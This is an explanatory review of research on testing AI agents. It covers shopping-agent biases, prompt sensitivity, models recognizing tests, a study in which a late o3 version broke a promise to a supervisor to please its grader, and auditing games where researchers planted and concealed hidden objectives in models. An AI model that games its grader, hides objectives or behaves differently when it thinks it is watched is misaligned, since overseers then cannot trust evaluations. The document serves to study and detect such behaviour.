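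A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models chose it. If all eight products were identical, an impartial buyer would choose each place 12.5% of the time. By the published estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the second place in the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner 37% of the time. Gemini would choose the third place in the top row most often, at 20%. With Claude or GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost about twice as much as the same product in the bottom row and sell equally well.

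The researchers then checked two possible explanations for the effect of position. The models might have had trouble reading screenshots, but position still mattered when they got the products as a plain text list. They might also have taken the order as a recommendation, but telling them to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and reduced the effect for Gemini without eliminating it. Also telling them to prioritize price had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 then responded to price almost six times as strongly and to ratings about half as strongly.

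Allouah and colleagues also varied one thing at a time (VOTAT), using eight listings that were identical except that one had a slightly better price or rating. When one listing's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 15.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. These tests are easier to interpret than the randomized pages because only one answer is right, but only the randomized pages measure how much rating an agent would give up for a lower price.

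### Effects that depend on other inputs

The formula above assumes that a label or a price cut adds the same amount to the score whatever else is on the page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers' software, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent sees them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in its cart. The researchers tested 17 models in over 80,000 runs, adding lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one page or neither.

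In the original pairs, the products could differ in both price and rating. A second set of pairs had equal ratings, and in a third condition the researchers also made the prices of those pairs equal. The table shows by how many percentage points a lower price or an added line raised the chance of a purchase:

| | Lower price, original pairs | Lower price, equal ratings | Added line, original pairs | Added line, equal ratings | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
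|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4* | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4* | 2.4* | 9.7 |
| People | 9.4* | – | 9.9 | – | – |

(An asterisk marks an effect that could be due to chance.)

Testing only the original pairs would suggest that price has little effect on o3's choices, while testing only pairs with equal ratings would suggest that little else affects them. When the researchers made the prices equal too, the preference for the formerly cheaper product largely disappeared. The agents must therefore have been responding to the displayed price and not to some other quality of cheap products.

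Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a hierarchy, deciding by rating if they can and by price if the ratings are equal. However, results in percentage points can give this impression even when the effects of rating and price add up. Suppose that being cheaper adds 2 to a product's lead over its rival in score, and being more expensive subtracts 2. If the ratings are equal, the formula gives the product an 88% chance of being chosen when it is cheaper and 12% when it is more expensive, a gap of 76 points. If the product also has a rating advantage worth 4, the chances are 99.8% and 88%, a gap of only 12 points. The change may also have occurred because the pairs with equal ratings were different products from the original ones. The comparison in the last two columns avoids this second problem because it uses the same pairs.

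Other results fit a hierarchy of priorities better. Large differences in price or rating affected choices only slightly more than small ones did, and we would expect a bigger gap if the agents were weighing price and rating. One sentence about the user could also reorder an agent's priorities. When the instructions said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, agents followed the added line almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. When the instructions said that the user distrusted experts, the line had almost no effect.

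The researchers also conclude that agents are often three to ten times as easy to influence as people. In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the chance of a purchase by more than 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. However, the human figures come from 30 paid volunteers who made 50 choices each. Some may have chosen carelessly, which would make people look harder to influence than they are.

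### The same input, different outputs

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's wording is. Cherep and colleagues set it to 0.1, nearly the minimum, but ran OpenAI's reasoning models at 1. A third of each model's runs on the original pairs had no added line. The design included ten such runs per pair, which can serve as no-change trials.

The effect of randomness depends on the agent and the task. When ratings and prices were equal, GPT-4.1 Nano apparently chose whichever product it had viewed first about 96% of the time, so randomness and all other influences together changed only about 4% of its choices.

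Other behavior is much less consistent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models would break a promise to finish a coding task. They ran each version about 300 times, and two of the versions broke the promise in 40% and 24% of runs. Someone who ran each of these two versions once would have only a 30% chance of seeing the first break its promise and the second keep it. There is a 55% chance that both would behave the same way, and a 14% chance that the better one would look worse.

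Models can be nearly deterministic, as Holtzman and Tan write, but only in some conditions. A tester can lower the temperature to get repeatable answers, but then learns how the agent behaves at a setting its users may not have.

### Wording and format

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial changes in prompt format, such as spacing or separators, could shift the accuracy of the model Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. A score from a single format may therefore depend more on the format than on the model's ability.

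Experimenters can check whether a result depends on a prompt's wording by varying the wording. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park et al., 2025) tested models on 30 versions of every question, combining three phrasings of the instructions with ten formats. In one test, a story mentioned that Lena "was running" down the stairs, which leaves open whether she reached the bottom. In such cases, people accepted the statement that she was not yet downstairs 71% of the time, while the models accepted it only 18% of the time. A result that holds across 30 versions is unlikely to come from one unlucky phrasing, but it may still depend on something all 30 have in common. The seven models tested all date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

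To test the effect of wording, Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite the title of one product in each category of their shop. They ran 200 trials with each title, using the same page layouts. A mousepad's new title put "Large" and "Non-Slip Waterproof" near the front and dropped some repetition. The mousepad's market share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and by 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though this last increase could be due to chance. Across all the products and models, three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. Small changes of wording therefore usually have little effect but occasionally have a large one, and a tester can't tell which without trying them.

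The way researchers score answers can matter as much as the wording of the questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes how models answered harmful requests after being told, for example, that the situation was hypothetical. When the answers were scored by looking for keywords, this kind of framing had a significant effect in 1 of 140 comparisons, which would suggest that it hardly mattered. When a language model judged the same kind of answers, the effect was significant in 21 of the 140.

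### Earlier steps in a task

As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, an agent has both a language model and a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. The language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the history, and that history can change what the agent does.

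In the two-tab shop, every agent ended with the same two products to choose from, but the order in which it had viewed them varied. With equal ratings and prices, viewing a product first raised its chance of being chosen by 92.7 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 42.7 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4 also favored the product it had viewed last, by 23.5 points, although it favored the first product in Allouah's text list. A preference for the first or last item therefore seems to depend on both the model and the interface, so a tester cannot assume that it will carry over to a different model or interface.

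Earlier turns can also keep influencing results after later turns are replaced. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked judge models whether conversation transcripts came from tests or real use. The answers depended partly on which model was in the original conversation, and every judge found transcripts from one Claude model the most like real use. The researchers then removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judge write replacements. The identity of the original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in the answers, with no downward trend as more messages were replaced.

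These effects all arose within one task or conversation. Many agents also keep notes between sessions. An experiment that starts every run afresh cannot show how those notes affect behavior, so researchers would have to vary them as well. Even then, Moore's theorem implies that they could not rule out a hidden state that affects behavior only after a longer history than they had tested.

### Updates

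While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers reran part of the experiment with the same products and found that the slight preference for the bottom row had become a clear preference for the top row. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper both changed. A seller who relied on tests of the old version would have been wrong about where to place a product.

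A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly.

Not every update improves on the last. When one of eight otherwise identical listings had a slightly higher rating, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 57.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 6.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 28.7%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures are of little use for predicting what a current agent will buy, but anyone who keeps the test pages can rerun the experiments after each update.

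### Models that recognize a test

A switch box responds in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. An AI model may not, because the text it receives can reveal that it is in a test. Researchers call a model's recognizing or suspecting this evaluation awareness. We can write its behavior as

output = f(inputs, T)

where T is 1 if the model takes the situation for a test and 0 if it does not. If T makes no difference, tests are a good guide to ordinary use. If T does make a difference and the model recognizes every test, the tester only ever sees f(inputs, 1), while users get f(inputs, 0). More runs and better randomization of the other inputs do not help, because T never changes. It is like a switch that the tester's own presence holds down.

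Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In their own study, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are also better at detecting tests.

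These scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts in Li's collection but only 56% of the real ones, and most of the rest were agents' coding sessions. A judge who called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60. The wording of the question also matters. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always recognized a test when asked where the conversation came from, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind it. The two questions differ slightly, since people can write a test around practical work, but a tester who asked only one would have got a misleading answer.

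Asking may also suggest the idea to the model. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified.

Another method is to look for signs of evaluation awareness without asking the model about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) did this in six open models. It looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated prompts about a real user from prompts about an evaluator. At each model's best layer, this pattern also distinguished test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would (correlations below 0.19).

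A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has not noticed a test. But the low correlations are also limited evidence, because a measure that is almost always zero cannot correlate strongly with most other measures. Test questions and real conversations also differ in subject and style, so the internal pattern may partly reflect those differences. The researchers got stronger evidence by shifting the internal activity of four models towards the pattern seen on test questions, which generally made the models mention tests more often.

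In the experiments with harmful requests, calling the situation hypothetical made one small model, Qwen2-7B, comply 30 percentage points more often. Telling models that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by about 5 points on average, and by as much as 44 points in one model. "Real" and "graded" had similar effects, which the theory that models behave well because someone is watching does not explain. Perhaps models take both statements to mean that the answer matters. A model that is told it is in a test may also behave differently from one that works it out.

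Holtzman and Tan's claim that language models have no observer effects is therefore hard to maintain as a general rule. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test that the results were unreliable.

### Changing what a model believes

Even a reliable behavioral result can have more than one explanation. De Langis and colleagues note that a model may match human answers through a quite different process. Similarly, a model may keep its promises because its developers want it to, or because it expects its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward it. If the grader rewards what the developers want, both explanations predict the same behavior.

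Højmark and colleagues separated them by teaching a model that the two disagreed. They did not put this in the prompt, because a model might not believe it or might take it for a test. They cite a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and did what the users wanted. Instead, they trained the belief into the model:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what each party wanted. The documents did not describe how any AI model behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.
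2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish the job only by using it.

The swap solved a problem from earlier trials with coding style, in which the researchers had taught models only one party's preference. The models tended to assume that the other parties shared it, so the results did not show whom the models were trying to please.

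The researchers applied the method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each explanation predicts a broken promise and how often the models broke it:

| What the copy learned | If it follows its developers | If it follows the grader | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | rarely | often | 40% | 87% |
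| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | often | rarely | 24% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader, with a gap of 78 percentage points. The early version leaned the same way, but its gap was only 16 points. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the early version had before the extra training, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original model, largely keeps this side effect out of the measured effect of the belief, because both copies were trained on documents about the same parties and preferences.

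A similar experiment used preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is more honest than the other. Across four versions from the same training run, later versions sided with the grader more often, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. They had also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party correctly.

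This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. It is weaker evidence about AI models in general, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A negative result would have been hard to interpret, since the models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents. Training on millions of words may also change more than one belief, so the copies may differ from the original in unchecked ways. The method requires retraining the model, which few users of an agent can do.

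## Tests of probing on AI models with known hidden behavior

When a tester finds nothing wrong with an ordinary AI model, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore train a hidden behavior into a model and have people or programs look for it without being given a description of it. These tests, called auditing games, show how often probing finds the hidden behavior.

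### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

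Four teams investigated the model, knowing only that something about it was concerning. Three had its weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data. All three found the objective by searching the data, examining the model's internal activity and prompting it in unusual ways, and the fastest took 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

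This is weak evidence about what outsiders can do, because only one team worked from outside. The other three had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The documents also described the flaws that the model exploited, so a team that searched them could find part of the answer by reading.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start each run without that knowledge. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to an automated auditor. The auditor found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and a version that pooled findings from many runs found it 42% of the time.

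### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to disclose the behavior, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

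The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could write system instructions, send messages and hold long conversations. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. With 16 runs per model, each figure below summarizes 896 runs:

| What the auditor had besides conversation | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A way to shift the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
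| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Reply openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor can write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text. These methods can reveal information that its ordinary answers would omit, but most chat interfaces do not offer them.

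Without the helper model, the same three methods were no better than plain conversation. The auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, much as the people who built chatbots with BotDesigner ignored its testing feature. The helper contributed mainly by trying many different prompts.

Using conversation alone, the auditor identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. It rarely discovered that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. This behavior follows an AND rule, because the user has to ask for feedback and appear to work at Anthropic. If 1 in 100 random requests asked for feedback and, independently, 1 in 100 mentioned working at Anthropic, 300 random requests would have only a 3% chance of including one that did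 both. Ordinary tests can miss any behavior with a rare trigger for the same reason.

The auditor learned which input to vary from simulated user messages. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then made a simple comparison of how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against disclosure.

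Other tools misled the auditor. Auditors that read Petri's results sent the model about a third as many messages of their own, and half of these auditors used their messages to follow up ideas from those results, such as self-preservation. Shifting the models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have.

The hit rate also depends on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged over all tools, it was 51% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against disclosure, and 22% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On these conversation-trained models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Text completion did best on models trained on documents (up to 87%), perhaps because continuing a text resembles the way those models learned the behavior.

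These figures are a poor guide to how often an auditor would correctly diagnose an unfamiliar model, because the auditor knew that every model had a hidden behavior and could get up to nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty. But much stronger models are now available, and they would probably find more hidden behaviors.

### When the inputs are known

Wrong guesses matter more when the auditor doesn't know whether there is a fault. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this with simpler systems and a stronger auditor, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight statistical models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure. They also made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and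 some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value.

The auditor could not see inside the models. It wrote short programs that sent in details of invented patients and received the predictions, and it typically finished in 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversed effects.

Several differences may explain why this result is far better than those on AuditBench. Each prediction model had a fixed list of inputs, gave the same answer every time and had no memory. The auditor was also much more capable, and its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. The researchers also wrote an ordinary program to look for these flaws, and it found all 24, so they were not very difficult to find for anyone who knew what to look for.

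The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small features of the model, while 15% of all checked reports described something the researchers could not find. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found one. This ranking helps a user whose model is flawed, but it doesn't help a user find out whether a model is flawed. On the unflawed models, the problem listed first passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 runs the researchers could not find that problem in the model. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report before a person reads it, which is easy here because the program can also query the model.

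### Questions chosen by an algorithm

GPT-6 Astra had to decide which patients to invent. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) instead use an algorithm to choose every question, a method they call agent interrogation. It works on agents that plan, such as a delivery robot, and learns what each action requires and what the action changes. For example, loading a package requires the robot and the package to be in the same place, and afterwards the package is in the truck.

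Even a small agent, with two actions and five facts, has about 280 million possible models. For each pair of an action and a fact, the fact may have to be true before the action, have to be false, or not matter, and the action may make the fact true, make it false or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are impossible because an action cannot make true what was already true, or false what was already false. That leaves seven possibilities for each of the ten pairs, or 7¹⁰ models in total.

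The algorithm avoids checking them one by one:

1. It starts with an empty model and picks one detail to settle, such as whether loading changes the package's location.
2. It writes down the rival answers (loading makes the fact true, makes it false, or leaves it alone).
3. For two rivals at a time, it searches for a starting situation and a series of instructions on which they predict different results.
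4. It runs the agent on those instructions in a simulator, and records how many steps succeed and how things stand at the end.
5. It rejects any rival that predicted something else, along with every more detailed model that includes it.
6. It moves on to the next detail.

One such question has the robot load the same package twice. The second attempt fails, which shows that loading changes the package's location, since both attempts would succeed if the package stayed where it was. When the agent cannot carry out the instructions at all, the algorithm finds a situation in which the failed action works, then checks the facts that differ between the two situations one at a time. It uses VOTAT only for this step, and otherwise chooses whichever test will distinguish two rival hypotheses.

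Verma and colleagues tried the method on ten standard planning problems, including these three:

| Problem | Facts | Actions | Details to settle | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot moves balls) | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics (trucks deliver packages) | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

(The number of details is twice the number of facts times the number of actions.)

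The researchers prove that the algorithm always ends with a model that behaves exactly like the agent. Unlike Angluin's L*, it needs no teacher, because the lists of facts and actions limit what the model can be. But the proof depends on strong assumptions: the user supplies a vocabulary that covers everything the agent's actions depend on, the same action always has the same result, and the simulator reports correctly what happened. If the agent predicts its own behavior instead of running in a simulator, the algorithm learns only what the agent reports about itself, which may be wrong.

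In 2023, Verma, Rushang Karia and Srivastava extended the approach to actions with random results, in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*. Their algorithm repeats each test and estimates the probability of every outcome from its frequency. This removes one obstacle to using the method on AI models, but the method still needs a vocabulary, and nobody has a complete list of the facts about a prompt that can affect a language model's answer.

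### How well AI models explore

An AI's ability to do the probing depends partly on how well it explores systems in general. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of a puzzle in which objects switch on a machine, similar to the one that Samiei and colleagues later gave to adults. There were four or eight objects, two of which mattered, and the models had up to 32 steps to put objects on the machine or take them off.

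With eight objects, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible answers. A program that always took the most informative step needed about as many steps for AND rules as for OR rules, but the language models did worse on AND rules. Some models sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

The models had trouble both choosing tests and interpreting the results. When the researchers gave them the records of the most informative tests, all the models did better on AND rules, but most still made mistakes. The researchers then had each model list possible explanations, removed duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. The model had to choose steps that would rule out as many explanations as possible, and it crossed off explanations as the results came in. With enough explanations on the list, the models did as well on AND rules as on OR rules.

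More recent models may not need this help. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every puzzle that had a fixed AND or OR rule. The puzzles had at most five objects, and the instructions named both types of rule, so the comparison with the earlier models is not quite fair.

They then made the puzzle harder by changing the rule without warning. At first A and B together switched on the machine, but after three successes it needed C, D and E instead. Some agents also had a written plan that took them from single objects to combinations and then to checking their conclusions. Others had both the plan and a monitor, a second model that told them when a rule seemed to have stopped working. Each group had 50 runs:

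| | No help | Plan | Plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered before seeing any effect of the change (wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Kept testing and found the new rule | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Kept testing but answered wrongly | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Alderete and colleagues mainly report the success rate among agents that kept testing, which rises from 73.3% without help to 95.3% with the plan and monitor. This measure excludes agents that stopped too early, and the researchers chose it only after an earlier experiment had revealed that problem. Across all runs, the success rate was 70% without help, 68% with the plan alone and 90% with both. The plan made agents better at finding the new rule, but it also led more of them to trigger the change and then answer before noticing it.

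The monitor's instructions described exactly this kind of change, so the experiment does not show that agents would notice one that nobody had expected. The researchers also wrote monitors for machines that worked only 70% of the time and for machines on which the order of the objects mattered, but these brought no reliable gain. With the unreliable machine, agents succeeded 77% of the time without help and 73% with the plan and monitor. When order mattered, the rates were 20% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are discouraging for using such a scaffold to probe AI models, whose answers vary randomly and can depend on the order of events. However, Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model.

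Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly AI models have improved at exploration. The benchmark is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. When it appeared in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz also gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

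The weaknesses GX-Chen and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence about what current models can do. But an auditor, unlike a player who learns when they have won a game, gets no confirmation that it has found a hidden behavior or that none remain.

### Planted and natural behaviors

Behaviors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in training. Planted behaviors could be easier to find because training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerged more diffusely.

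There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers often train their models to resist disclosure, while a model with an accidental quirk may not hide it. A planted behavior may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The comparison model was Qwen3-14B, so the check probably covered the smaller AuditBench models and not the Llama versions behind the main results. It still shows that an auditor can fail because the planted behavior is weak.

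Success can also depend on what a model writes while it reasons. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor tried to identify biases about race, gender or age that researchers had planted in medical models. When it worked from outside the models, it succeeded more often with those whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). A bias that never appears in a model's written reasoning may be much harder to find, whether or not someone planted it.

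*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviors that nobody had planted. Its automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for anything unexpected in the responses. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, to find the cause. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

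In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names evidently caused the error, much as familiar names misled the students with the simulated cherry tree.

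This is VOTAT with enough repetitions to rule out chance, and it worked without access to the model's internals. But we can't tell from this result how often such probing succeeds. The researchers' main evaluation left out edits that changed several things at once and behaviors that shifted for no apparent reason, so it covers only behaviors whose causes an experiment can isolate.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the effect of an edit. The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, but here predictions made with them were no better than those made from reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behavior shows up inside the model as an idea that is absent from the prompt, while the cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt.

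This explanation is plausible, but the tests differed in their tasks as well as in the origin of the behavior. In an auditing game, the auditor has to discover an unknown behavior, whereas here it already knew the behavior and had to predict whether a particular edit would change it. To isolate the effect of planting a behavior, researchers would have to set the same task for planted and unplanted behaviors.

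Automated auditors also have trouble creating realistic situations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that a scenario invented entirely by an auditor may look contrived, which can lead the model to realize it is being tested. It proposes starting from records of real coding sessions and having the model continue them.

### Whether outside access is enough

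The easiest way to learn about a model is to ask it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model can teach a person about its own behavior by working out what the person does not understand and adapting its explanations. They accept that this approach depends on the model's cooperation and may miss important behaviors if the model deceives the user.

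Even a cooperative model may describe its own behavior inaccurately. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. Neither model predicted its own answers more accurately than the other model did. A model's account of its own behavior is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test.

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that even careful testing from outside is not enough. Nobody can try every input, and an auditor with access to the weights can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behavior. Such an auditor can also retrain the model to see what it can do, or examine parts of a system separately, such as a filter that hides some of the model's output. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how developers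 trained and tested the model.

The auditing games give this argument some support. In Marks's game, the only team without inside access failed to find the model's hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, from 2025, in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

However, access to a model's internals has often helped little. On AuditBench, every tool that reads or changes a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that work from outside the model. Liu and Yang let their auditor see the weights of two networks, but its descriptions of them were barely more accurate, scoring 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without, where 1 is perfect.

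Casper and colleagues' argument is about what a rigorous audit requires, not which tool currently finds the most, so these results do not refute it. With the best outside tool, the AuditBench auditor missed the hidden behavior in 42% of runs, even though it had been told there was one. Better inside tools might close that gap, but the ones tested did not.
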